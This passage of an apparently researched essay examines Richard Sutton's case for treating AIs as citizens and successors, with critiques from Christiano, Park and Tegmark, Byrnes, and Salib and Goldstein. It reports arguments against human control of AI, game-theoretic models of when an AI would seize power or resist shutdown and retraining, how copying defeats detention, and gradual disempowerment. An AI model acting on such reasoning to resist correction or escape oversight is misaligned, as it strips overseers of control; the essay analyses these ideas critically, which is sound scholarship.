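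Neither point shows that people should leave an AI's goals alone. People with very different values agree on many things they don't want an AI to do, such as poisoning a reservoir, and its makers can try to prevent those without settling people's other disagreements. Someone who suspects that human goals are mistaken also has a reason to keep the power to correct an AI, because the AI may have learned the same mistakes. The question about authority is more awkward for a company or government that wants to give its own values to an AI everyone else will have to live with. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who discussed the talk with Sutton on stage, agreed that deciding whose values AI should have is a considerable challenge.

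Sutton's positive case was an analogy with human society, where people have different goals and mostly find common ground without anyone making their goals the same. He thought AIs could have similar freedom without necessarily causing conflict, and that their values need not match human values perfectly. But human differences are easier to live with because humans are alike in other ways. They all need food and sleep, they can be in only one place at a time, and hardly any of them could defeat all their neighbours at once.

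Rifat also reports Sutton saying that unrestricted autonomy would not suit every AI system, with self-driving vehicles as an example. Sutton thought it appropriate to regard AIs as citizens only in certain contexts, but Rifat records no rule for identifying those contexts. How far the exception extends depends on why it covers self-driving vehicles.

Perhaps a self-driving car has no interests of its own, so choosing its goals doesn't wrong it. In that case, only AIs that are persons, in something like Ward's sense, would have a claim to freedom. Perhaps the reason is instead that a car with bad goals could kill people. But a superintelligent AI with bad goals could kill many more, so this reason would justify denying freedom to the AIs that Sutton wanted to free. Or perhaps the reason is that driving is a job with duties. A taxi driver is a free citizen, but the passenger still picks the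 destination, and the driver needs a licence and has to stop at red lights. An AI citizen could drive a taxi on the same terms. This last reading fits the comparison with citizens best, and it allows a good deal of regulation.

### Giving up control without giving up oversight

Sutton contrasted tools with citizens. The table below adds an AI under no rules, and fills in details that he did not spell out:

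| | Tool | Citizen-like AI | AI under no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets its goals? | Its designer or owner | The AI, starting from whatever its training gave it | The AI, starting from whatever its training gave it |
| What law binds it? | None directly, since the law binds its maker and user | The law that binds humans, perhaps with extra rules for software | None |
| Who may stop it? | Its owner, at any time and for any reason | Police and courts, on legal grounds and with a right of appeal | Nobody has the authority, though a stronger agent might manage it |

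The non-control principle requires people to treat AIs as citizens rather than tools. It does not require exempting AIs from all rules, although "people should not control AIs" can easily sound like a call for that. Sutton's argument from slavery does not support such an exemption either. A freed slave is subject to ordinary law, and police who arrest her for theft do not enslave her again.

The citizen and the lawless AI have the same entry in the first row, so they differ only in oversight. A citizen AI can still be stopped, but citizenship changes who may stop it and on what grounds. An owner can switch off a tool for any reason, but a court needs a reason that it could also apply to somebody else.

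It is harder to tell whether Sutton would accept an off switch that only a court could use. In Toronto he warned against restraining AIs to an inferior status, and humans do not have to carry a device that lets a judge switch them off. But the law puts extra burdens on people with unusual powers. Airline pilots, for example, have to pass medical examinations, and few people think this makes them second-class citizens. A special rule for AIs might be acceptable on the same basis if it responded to something they can do, such as copying themselves, and did not apply merely because they are AIs.

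The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2024) give a reason to take this middle position seriously in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that AI developers ought to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, and that doing both would be extremely hard once such systems exist. Citizenship is an attempt to avoid both the mistreatment AIs might suffer if treated as tools and the danger they might pose to everyone else if put under no rules, but it only works if the law can restrain them.

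### Which laws would work on software?

Societies oversee their citizens by requiring licences for dangerous work, keeping records and investigating suspicious conduct. If someone breaks the law, a court can order compensation, a fine or detention. These methods developed for beings with one body who think at roughly the same speed as the judge. An AI might think much faster and copy itself, and neither of Sutton's 2023 talks is known for proposing how the law should cope with that.

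Licences might work better on software than on people. An examiner has to test human drivers one at a time, but a thorough test of one program also applies to every identical copy. This advantage shrinks if the copies keep learning after the test, as the systems that interest Sutton are meant to do, because each copy changes in its own way and the licence goes out of date. Identical copies also share their faults. If a regulator found a dangerous flaw in an AI that ran a thousand hospitals, the regulator would have to either suspend the AI in all of them at once or leave it running with the flaw while looking for a replacement.

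An AI could also be easier to investigate than a human. A computer can log what an AI does, and an investigator with a saved copy could put it back into the same situation to see whether it does the same thing again, which is impossible with a human suspect. But human citizens usually have some protection against searches and being made to testify against themselves. If AIs had the same protection, investigators would lose much of this advantage. A society would have to decide how much equality to give up for better monitoring.

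Courts would struggle to keep up with fast AIs. Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a human, the figure Moravec used for minds moved into computers. A one-day hearing would give it the equivalent of almost three years of human thinking time, and a six-month case would give it five centuries. A court can still make an AI pay for limited harm already done, provided the AI has money and wants to keep it, but it can do little about harm that is fast and permanent. Software judges could keep up, but then AIs would be deciding how the law applies to AIs.

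Copying also makes responsibility unclear. If one copy commits fraud and passes the money to another, a court that treats them as separate persons may have nobody to collect from. It could instead treat all the copies as one legal person, much as the law treats a company with many branches. Each copy would then have a reason to monitor the others. But copies that separated years ago and have since learned different things would be liable for acts they had no part in. Voting raises the same problem, since an AI with a vote could make a million copies of itself the night before an election.

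Detention works least well. Prison stops a burglar from burgling houses because a burglar can only be in one place. An AI in custody could have a copy running in another country and a backup on a hidden disk. To detain it, the authorities would need to find and halt every copy, which would take a power over the world's computers close to the control that Sutton wants people to give up. Because courts rather than owners would hold this power, it would still be oversight in the sense used here, but that might not reassure an AI that feared a corrupt court. Detention may also deter an AI less than a human, because a paused program does not age or get bored.

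Some of these problems look solvable. A legislature could require AIs to register their copies, keep money in reserve against future damages and get permission before doing anything irreversible. But passing a law doesn't create an enforcer strong enough to uphold it. Police can usually arrest a citizen because hardly any citizen can defeat the state. Against an AI that could, people would need similarly strong AIs willing to enforce the law on their behalf, as in Moravec's plan for companies that suppress rogues. The comparison with citizens is therefore more useful for AIs that are still weaker than the society around them than for the more powerful AIs that Sutton called successors.

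### Intelligence and dominance

Agüera y Arcas thought that people worry too much about who will be stronger. He said that discussions of AI risk often reflect a view of intelligence as a place in a dominance hierarchy, which he considered patriarchal, and he preferred to think about technology in ecological terms. He also said that there are "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said that his own goal was to find approaches that avoid dominance.

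The historical claim is true only if it is about deliberate extermination. Humans have driven hundreds of other species to extinction, mostly by accident. Ecology is not reassuring either, since species regularly lose their habitats to better competitors. Agüera y Arcas has a stronger point if he means that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to rule, but a powerful AI can be dangerous without that desire.

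### Succession in Shanghai

Sutton gave the talk "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes passages in which he said of succession that "we should embrace it and prepare for it" rather than fear or resist it. He asked why people would want "more intelligent beings kept subservient to us". He expected AI to become "more important in almost all ways than ordinary humans" and called succession inevitable, a claim he later defended at more length.

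Sutton counts enhanced humans as well as machines among the successors. Turing Post's *FOD#20*, a newsletter from the same year, quotes him as saying that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors", and that nobody need see this as bad. He had made a similar point in Toronto, where he said that people will inevitably use technology to augment themselves. This makes succession easier to accept for people who are able and willing to be enhanced, but not for anyone else.

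Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the talk sympathetically in *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023). By his account, Sutton did not claim that the machines would kill anyone, and he expected humanity to be able to arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. Clark called this position somewhat heterodox and admired Sutton's forthrightness. Hanson had also compared humans among powerful robots to retirees, but he at least relied on property rights to protect them. A retirement plan protects retirees only if they can make someone honour it, and the phrase "comfortable retirement" does not specify how humans could do that.

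Park and Tegmark also attribute to Sutton the much harsher-sounding claims that the machines would quickly "displace us from existence" and that people ought to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Sutton took both lines from Moravec's *Robot*, which assumed that the machines would share human goals and values. Sutton's own question about keeping more intelligent beings subservient leaves out that condition and mentions only their intelligence.

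The Toronto talk gives a reason to include AIs in society but no reason to let them lead it, because citizenship does not depend on intelligence. A brilliant physicist has one vote and has to obey the same laws as everyone else. Sutton could reply that he is predicting that AIs will come to lead. If AIs are free to work, trade and own property, and are much better at these things than humans, they may end up with most of the wealth and influence without anyone handing it to them. That is plausible, and people would then have to settle the terms of their retirement beforehand, while they could still enforce them.

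Park and Tegmark worried about what talk of this kind does to its audience. They modelled a contest between a movement that wants AI to augment human workers and a movement that wants AI to replace them. Each member of the pro-human movement can pay a cost c to help it unite. Let B be everything the member expects to gain from victory, with later gains counting for less, and suppose that unity raises the chance of victory from q₀ to q₁. Joining is worthwhile if:

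B × (q₁ − q₀) > c

For example, let B be 100 and c be 5. If unity raises the chance of victory from 20% to 30%, a member gains 10 on average and should join. A "defeatist" thinks the other side is so strong that unity would raise the chance only from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is worth 0.1, so the defeatist stays out. A "collaborationist" expects to be better off if the other side wins, which makes B negative, and would not join even if c were 0.

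Park and Tegmark listed Sutton's remarks about embracing succession among statements that could make people collaborationist, and his remarks that it is inevitable among those that could make them defeatist. They did not call Sutton a collaborationist, and they wrote that such statements do not prove an intent to divide the movement.

A statement's effect on its audience does not make it false, and the model assumes that people have an interest in stopping replacement. The word "collaborationist" also fits badly, since it describes people who expect to gain personally, whereas Sutton was recommending an outcome in which humans become less important. Park and Tegmark's argument about inevitability is stronger. People who believe that resistance is hopeless stop resisting, so calling succession inevitable can make it more likely. Sutton's own session in Toronto had ended with some agreement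 that technological progress can look inevitable when it is not, and that culture and individual decisions can change its course.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, responded to the views of Sutton and of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, by telling a journalist that they were "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought it should be a crime to try to build AIs that could overpower people and were designed to have their own self-interest. Such a ban would be oversight of the people who build AIs, and it would prevent Sutton's more powerful AI citizens from existing.

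### Does intelligence make a successor worthy?

In a post on X, Sutton disputed that it would be bad for beings smarter than people to become powerful. He is right that their being smarter doesn't imply it would be bad, but it doesn't imply it would be good either. In his question in Shanghai, he treats "greater" and "more intelligent" as synonyms.

Sutton's own field offers a reason to keep them apart. The cleaning robot described earlier gets +1 for each patch of dirt it cleans. Suppose someone changes the reward function to give +1 for each patch the robot makes dirty, but leaves the learning algorithm alone. The robot will become just as skilful at spreading dirt as it would have been at removing it. A better learning algorithm would make it better at either task, but would not make it prefer cleaning.

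Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argued for a general version of this point, a narrower form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. One of the agents he used was AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every program q that could have produced what it has observed so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it scores each possible action a as follows and takes the action with the highest score:

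Score(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and R(q, a) is the total reward AIXI can expect if q is the true description of the world and it takes action a. The weights determine AIXI's predictions. Someone could replace R with almost any other reward without changing the weights, and the agent would understand the world equally well but pursue a completely different goal. Armstrong argued that physically possible agents can also have essentially arbitrary goals. Like Bostrom's thesis, this claim concerns only which agents are possible.

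A successor's intelligence would not guarantee that it was conscious either. Sutton seems to expect that it would be. He told a journalist that biological extinction was not the point, because human understanding, intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" could go on without "meat humans". But the neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, questions the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and that AI is unlikely to become conscious as it is currently developing, though this would be more plausible if it became more like a brain or a living thing. If Seth is right, an AI could outdo humans at every intellectual task and have no experiences. Its civilisation might resemble the one Yudkowsky imagined, in which many discoveries are made but nobody enjoys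 them.

Other philosophers are more optimistic about machine consciousness. They usually argue that a machine that did everything neurons do, in the same arrangement, would probably feel what a brain feels. That argument depends on the machine's similarity to a human brain, not on its intelligence, and a highly intelligent AI need not be similar to a brain.

Even a conscious successor with more moral importance than a human would not automatically be entitled to take over. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether some future being could deserve priority over humans as a human deserves priority over a frog, and he describes three ways this might come about. Most people would save a human before a frog, but few think this priority entitles humans to wipe out frogs.

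### What a successor would need besides intelligence

Some people who welcome succession set conditions for it beyond greater intelligence. Daniel Faggella, the founder of an AI research firm, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes as something that would come out of artificial general intelligence. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) reports that the central premise of a symposium he organised was that AI may become so superior to humans, both morally and intellectually, that it should guide the future of life on Earth.

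The moral half of the test is hard to apply. If a candidate disagreed with humans about what is right, people would have only their own values to judge whether it understood morality better than they did or was flawed. Faggella's interviewees also emphasise different things. The cosmologist Martin Rees makes stepping aside depend on consciousness in The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. For the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the successor is a whole civilisation rather than a single machine.

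In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) would allow a successor only as a last resort. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved from extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely anyway, they think a successor might be useful because it could preserve that value and pass it on. A published reply pointed out that such a successor would be poor insurance against a rogue superintelligence, which would probably try to take the successor's computers.

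*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, made a fuller case for replacing humanity on purpose. Shiller started from the common belief that people should not do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to themselves. This belief is puzzling when a choice also affects who will be born. If people keep heating the climate, many of those who later suffer will exist only because of that decision, so it will not have made them worse off. If the decision is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a future in which lives go less well, whoever is living them. Shiller argued that by the same reasoning people should create a future in which lives go much better, if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice.

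He then assumed that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, and that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty and bias. If so, the land, energy and materials that now support human lives could support much better artificial lives. Shiller concluded that people should engineer the extinction of their own species. He ruled out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He left open whether this would be a duty or just "the good and decent thing".

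Shiller considered the objection that people could improve themselves instead. He thought building good lives from scratch would probably be easier than repairing a body and mind that evolution had not made easy to repair, and that humans would still need a great deal of food and space. Another objection was that humans add to the world's diversity. He answered that designers could produce more variety than nature has, and that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. Given that concession, his argument requires most resources to go to the artificial beings, but it does not require human extinction.

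The weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that extinction would be a small sacrifice. Many people want grandchildren or care about projects, languages and religions that they hope will continue after their death. If those hopes count, even a comfortable extinction could be a great loss to the last generations. Shiller regarded attachment to the human species as a bias similar to favouring one's own sex or race. He also acknowledged that sceptics could treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

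Shiller's argument gives Sutton less support than its conclusion suggests. Shiller's replacements deserve the Earth because someone has designed them to have excellent lives and to be caring, wise and free of cruelty. People therefore have to choose what their successors will be like, which is one of the main kinds of control that Sutton rejects. An AI that was more intelligent than humans but whose character nobody had chosen might meet Shiller's conditions by luck, though he gives no reason to expect this.

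Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 whether an unaligned AI could deserve to inherit the future. An aligned AI, in his sense, is one that is trying to do what its operators want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. Christiano roughly guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own ends would recover about a quarter of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and thought more reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

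Christiano did think that some unaligned AIs would pass the test. His example was a simulated civilisation that evolved much as humanity did and then took over from it. The simulators could first check whether its members were kind, for instance by testing whether they would give another civilisation the same chance. He admitted that this was a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, but the example does show that a successor could be good without being under anyone's control, which is part of what Sutton believes. A reader objected that such a civilisation would pass only because its values happened to resemble human ones. That is probably true, but Sutton could accept it, because having human-like values is different from obeying humans.

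Christiano also separated the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether the future would be good if the AI got what it wanted. Sutton tends to run the two together. Christiano worried that compassionate people who argue for the welfare of AIs would end up arguing, without noticing, that people should be happy with whatever the AIs choose to do. Sutton's argument from slavery is about how people treat AIs, so at most it shows that AIs should be free. The case for embracing them as successors depends on whether the future would be good if they got what they wanted.

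Christiano thought that comparing AIs to companies was just as accurate as the common comparison to children. He asked readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises something like profit. It might also be very good at seeming human, because developers can train AIs to win sympathy, and then anyone who doubted its moral worth would look like a monster. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that pessimism about such futures often comes from a stereotype of unaligned AIs as alien minds with random preferences, such as the paperclip maximiser. Real AIs may be less strange than that. But PepsiCo is familiar, since people built it and work in it every day, and it is still far from obvious that a universe full of its descendants would be worth having.

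Christiano thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI would let them keep thinking about what they want and hand over later if that still seemed right, but they could not undo a handover they regretted. This is a strong reason for delay if people can align an AI, and if those in charge of it use the time to reflect rather than entrench themselves. Sutton could add that if the AI is a person, delay also harms it, because it would spend those years working for somebody else, and that Christiano's gamble leaves this harm out.

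## 2024 and 2025: decentralised cooperation in place of central control

Christiano's advice to keep an aligned AI and hand over later, if at all, assumes that somebody is in a position to wait and then decide, which Sutton denies. The Trajectory published *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with him in Faggella's series on worthy successors, on 9 August 2024. Over the following year, he developed the idea in its title into a political argument. In his view, people flourish by cooperating even though they have different goals and no common ruler. He thinks people and AIs could do the same, and that nobody should try to control their cooperation centrally.

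### Controlling AI and controlling people

Sutton argued against centralised control of AI in Edmonton on 22 May 2025, at the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific adviser. It was his first large public talk after the Turing Award, and the recording, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), went online that July. *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he said fear drives the calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He compared such measures to controls on human populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. His alternative was "decentralized cooperation", which Ground News' *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* explains as people or machines pursuing different goals to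 their mutual benefit.

He also spoke in Beijing that year and, on 11 September, in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called decentralised cooperation more sustainable and robust than a common purpose, and that he presented it alongside a four-step argument that AI will inevitably gain power. In *The future of AI*, an undated abstract for a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton wrote that the politics of AI "parallels the politics of people".

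Sutton argued most explicitly against central control in Heidelberg on 15 September 2025, in remarks published in *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. He asked who would hold the control over AI that people want, and suggested some government, perhaps Donald Trump's. He thought it reasonable to want control over one's own life but not over other people's, and said that frightened people were trying to grasp control they had "never really had". His alternative was a world with "no dominant forces", which he compared to coral reefs, jungles and the world of nations, where no nation dominates all the others. He said that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control.

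Sutton is right that nobody controls humanity as a whole. But a company that runs an AI model can currently retrain it, monitor it and switch it off. Most safety proposals are meant to preserve this more limited kind of control.

The comparison with speech restrictions and tariffs fits some of the measures better than others. A cap on computing power would stop some harmless research, much as censorship stops harmless pamphlets. Safety requirements are more like the rules for aircraft and medicines, which countries with free speech and free trade also have, because a badly designed aircraft can kill people who had no say in its design. All these measures restrict the people and companies who build AI. They don't force an AI to work against its will, so Sutton's argument from slavery doesn't apply, and to oppose them he needs a separate argument for the freedom of developers.

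In Heidelberg, Sutton described his views as libertarian and said that AI was at a stage that calls for "permissionless innovation". He strongly opposed a proposal for a United Nations framework on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. He said it was far too early to regulate AI and that he did not know how anyone could regulate something genuinely intelligent. In 2015 he had called for legal and political mechanisms for living with AIs, and he may still expect them to come later, but people can set terms most easily while AIs are weak.

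A world without dominant forces may also need rules to stay that way. Governments use competition law to stop one company from buying up or ruining the rest, and a limit on how much power any single AI or AI company can gather would serve Sutton's aim. In a March 2025 interview with BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he said that he would not work on military AI and that people "shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI". Without a ban, everyone would have to share his reluctance, because an army that built such an AI would gain an advantage over the armies that held back.

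Sutton's examples from nature are less comforting than he suggests. No species runs a coral reef, but many of the animals there get eaten, and humans could likewise be prey in a world that nobody dominates. A single species, our own, also now has great influence over whether reefs and jungles survive.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, thinks Sutton leaves out the most important option, which is to try to build a superintelligence that wants to treat people well. In Byrnes (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he objected that Sutton seems to think the only choices are to build superintelligence as fast as possible or to prevent it for ever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes also quoted a talk, given by April 2025, in which Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes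 replied that people can reason about future AIs from the algorithms that will produce them, as Sutton does in his own technical work.

### When cooperation lasts without a ruler

Game theorists have studied how agents with different goals can cooperate when nobody makes them. In their standard example, A and B deal with each other over and over. In each round, each of them either cooperates or cheats, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image:

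| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| A cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cheating whatever B does. Cheating gets A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change the result. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that A gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if A is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. Suppose that each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats for ever. A can expect:

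- from cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two agents who care at least half as much about the next round as about this one can therefore keep cooperating for ever. They don't need police or shared goals, or even to like each other. This result is the best formal support for Sutton's proposal, and much ordinary trade probably works this way.

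The result holds only if each agent can tell when the other has cheated and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew the last round, both would cheat in it, then have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Retaliation also has to leave the cheater worse off, which it won't if one side can defeat the other for good. Even when these conditions hold, mutual cheating is also stable, so agents who begin by cheating may never stop.

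Suppose that A can try to seize everything. If A wins, it gets 4 a round for ever. This is more than its share of 3 but less than the 6 that A and B produced together, because B no longer contributes. If A loses, it gets 0 for ever. With a probability p of winning, seizing everything is worth 4p/(1 − δ) and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), so A does better to seize everything if:

4p > 3, or p > 3/4

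The weight on the future has dropped out. However patient A is, it will stop cooperating once its chance of winning passes 75%, because patience makes the prize more attractive by exactly as much as it does continued trade. What matters is how much A gains from having B as a partner:

| What cooperation is worth to A each round | A does better to seize everything if its chance of winning is above |
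|---|---|
| 4 or more | Never |
| 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |

Sutton's proposal is therefore safest if AIs gain more from living with people than they could by taking what people have, or if they would probably lose a fight. He expects AIs to become much more capable than humans, which makes both conditions less likely to hold.

Patience can even make matters worse while power is shifting. Suppose that AIs would win a fight with probability 1/2 today and 9/10 after ten more rounds, and that both sides know it. The AIs do better to cooperate now and attack later. If humans wait, they get 3 a round for ten rounds and then an average of 0.4 a round, whereas attacking today gets them an average of 2 a round from the start. With δ at 0.5, waiting is worth about 6 to them and attacking 4, so they wait. With δ at 0.95, waiting is worth about 29 and attacking 40, so humans who care about the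 distant future have a reason to strike first. AIs that can work this out then have a reason to stop them.

### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that present law puts humans and AIs in this kind of trap. They consider AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough to stand some chance against humans but not to be sure of winning. Their argument does not require the AIs to be conscious or to be persons in a moral sense.

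The conflict begins because an AI is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap, so the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side, which gives the AI a reason to disempower people in general. People who foresee this have a stronger reason to act first.

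Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of which can either keep the peace or try to destroy or permanently disempower the other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, which the first table above illustrates if "cheats" is read as "attacks". Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

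Salib and Goldstein reject two legal remedies. The first, threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour, would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off, because it has little more to lose. The second is to give AIs a right not to be switched off arbitrarily. Salib and Goldstein think that humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting this right as AIs become more capable, and that it would often be too weak to bring peace, because people would lose roughly as much from it as AIs would gain.

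Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, although they too are powerful agents whose goals differ from the public's. A grand treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But in a small contract, people might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from each such deal, and both lose all the later deals if they go to war.

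Suppose that trade adds 4 to each side's payoff in the first table when both keep the peace, so that peace is worth 7 to each. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5, so a side that expects peace does better to keep it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. If q is the probability that the other side keeps the peace, keeping the peace is better when 7q > 5q + (1 − q), or q > 1/3. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but only if each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

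Salib and Goldstein also see these rights as a basis for oversight. A court can fine an AI that has money or exclude it from a market where it wants to trade, but it has little leverage over an AI that owns nothing. This fits Sutton's comparison of AIs with citizens. It also improves on that comparison, because Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for safety and so can avoid the problem of an AI that copies itself a million times before an election. Unlike Sutton, they want AIs to have a wide range of legal duties, with penalties for violence, fraud and attempts to gain more power.

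The proposal is weakest when power is very unequal. Salib and Goldstein set aside "high-power" AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. But they argue that long before reaching that point, an AI could surpass people at every task and still gain from trading with them, because people may keep a comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can design 100 molecules or inspect 20 bridges in an hour, while a person can design 1 molecule or inspect 2 bridges. The AI gives up 5 molecules for every bridge it inspects, and the person gives up only half a molecule. If the AI gives the person 2 molecules for each bridge the person inspects, both gain, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

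That shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. If the land and energy that support a bridge inspector for an hour could run another copy of the AI for an hour, the copy would inspect 20 bridges and the person only 2. An AI with no regard for people would then prefer to take the land and energy. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but seizing everything may bring much more, as in the lower rows of the second table.

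*Against Coercion* (2026) tries to explain why even a superintelligence would respect such rights. It proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which AIs own their weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) and the computers they need to exist. A superintelligence might stay loyal because the contract would protect AIs from one another as well as from humans. Hanson had a similar hope for robots that rely on property law among themselves. But AIs could protect one another with a contract that excluded humans, just as many human societies have excluded groups they wanted to exploit.

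*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and practical if AIs had rights as if they were mere objects, although giving AIs ownership of weights and computers would also seem to rule out an off switch. Human rights law already has principles for weighing one right against another and for due process when the state wants to override someone's rights, and the paper proposes extending these to AIs. An AI that showed signs of becoming dangerous could then lose its liberty on stated grounds, though this seems workable only if courts can keep up with the AI.

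Giving AIs rights could also make it harder to find out whether they are dangerous. According to *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), safety tests that put an AI in made-up situations to see how it reacts might violate its rights. Contract and property rights need not include protection from such tests, though full human rights might.

Sutton does not think the time for full rights has come. In BetaKit's *AI experts debate what it means to be a person*, which covers a May 2026 debate, he said that machines will one day be persons but "That time is not now." Salib and Goldstein's case could apply before then, because it depends on what an AI can do rather than on what it is.

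### Trading partners and colonists

Byrnes offered a historical example against relying on mutual benefit. When Europeans arrived in the Americas, both sides could have gained from peaceful trade, but the Europeans profited more by killing or enslaving the people living there and taking what they had. Many Native Americans helped the newcomers and allied with them, and Europeans later broke their treaties. Byrnes thinks that, in hindsight, Native Americans should have worried early and organised against the danger.

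In the game's terms, many colonists had a good chance of winning and valued the land more than the trade. The example also undermines Sutton's comparison with nations. No nation has dominated all the others, but some have still been conquered by stronger neighbours.

A defender of AI rights could reply that the victims lacked the protection Salib and Goldstein propose, because no impartial court would enforce a treaty against the colonists. But humans facing much stronger AIs would have no such court either, unless other AIs were willing to enforce the law. A better reply is that conquest was not universal. In parts of North America, the fur trade went on for generations while neither side could easily do without the other. That supports Sutton's case while power is fairly even, and gives reason to worry about what happens when it no longer is.

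Byrnes concludes that AIs could do everything better than people and still make the world good for people, if they cared about people for their own sake. Trade would then matter much less. He compares this to working adults, who could band together to take the property of their frail, retired parents, or kill their pets to save money, but don't want to because they like having them around. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce such an AI. Unless someone works that out, he thinks, decentralised cooperation makes people's safety depend on the AIs' interests.

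### Losing influence without a fight

The dangers so far all involve an attacker. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI is hostile and no single advance transforms AI's abilities. The AI researcher David Duvenaud described the mechanism in a talk, *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), a week after Sutton's in Edmonton. People steer society explicitly, through means such as votes and purchases, but also without trying to, because economies, governments and cultures have always depended on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence may weaken.

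A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. If it starts getting nearly all its money from taxes on AI companies, it can neglect its citizens with few consequences. They may still have the vote, but their strikes no longer threaten the government, and machines may count the votes and guard the polling stations. All this can happen without anyone breaking a law or seizing power.

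This is a more direct problem for Sutton than a violent takeover, because decentralised cooperation could cause it. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat competitors that keep human managers, so those competitors follow. Each step is voluntary and benefits the people who take it, but together the steps lead to a world in which hardly anything depends on humans. A single company cannot prevent this by holding back, because it would lose business to the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen human influence, and much of this is what Sutton calls centralised control.

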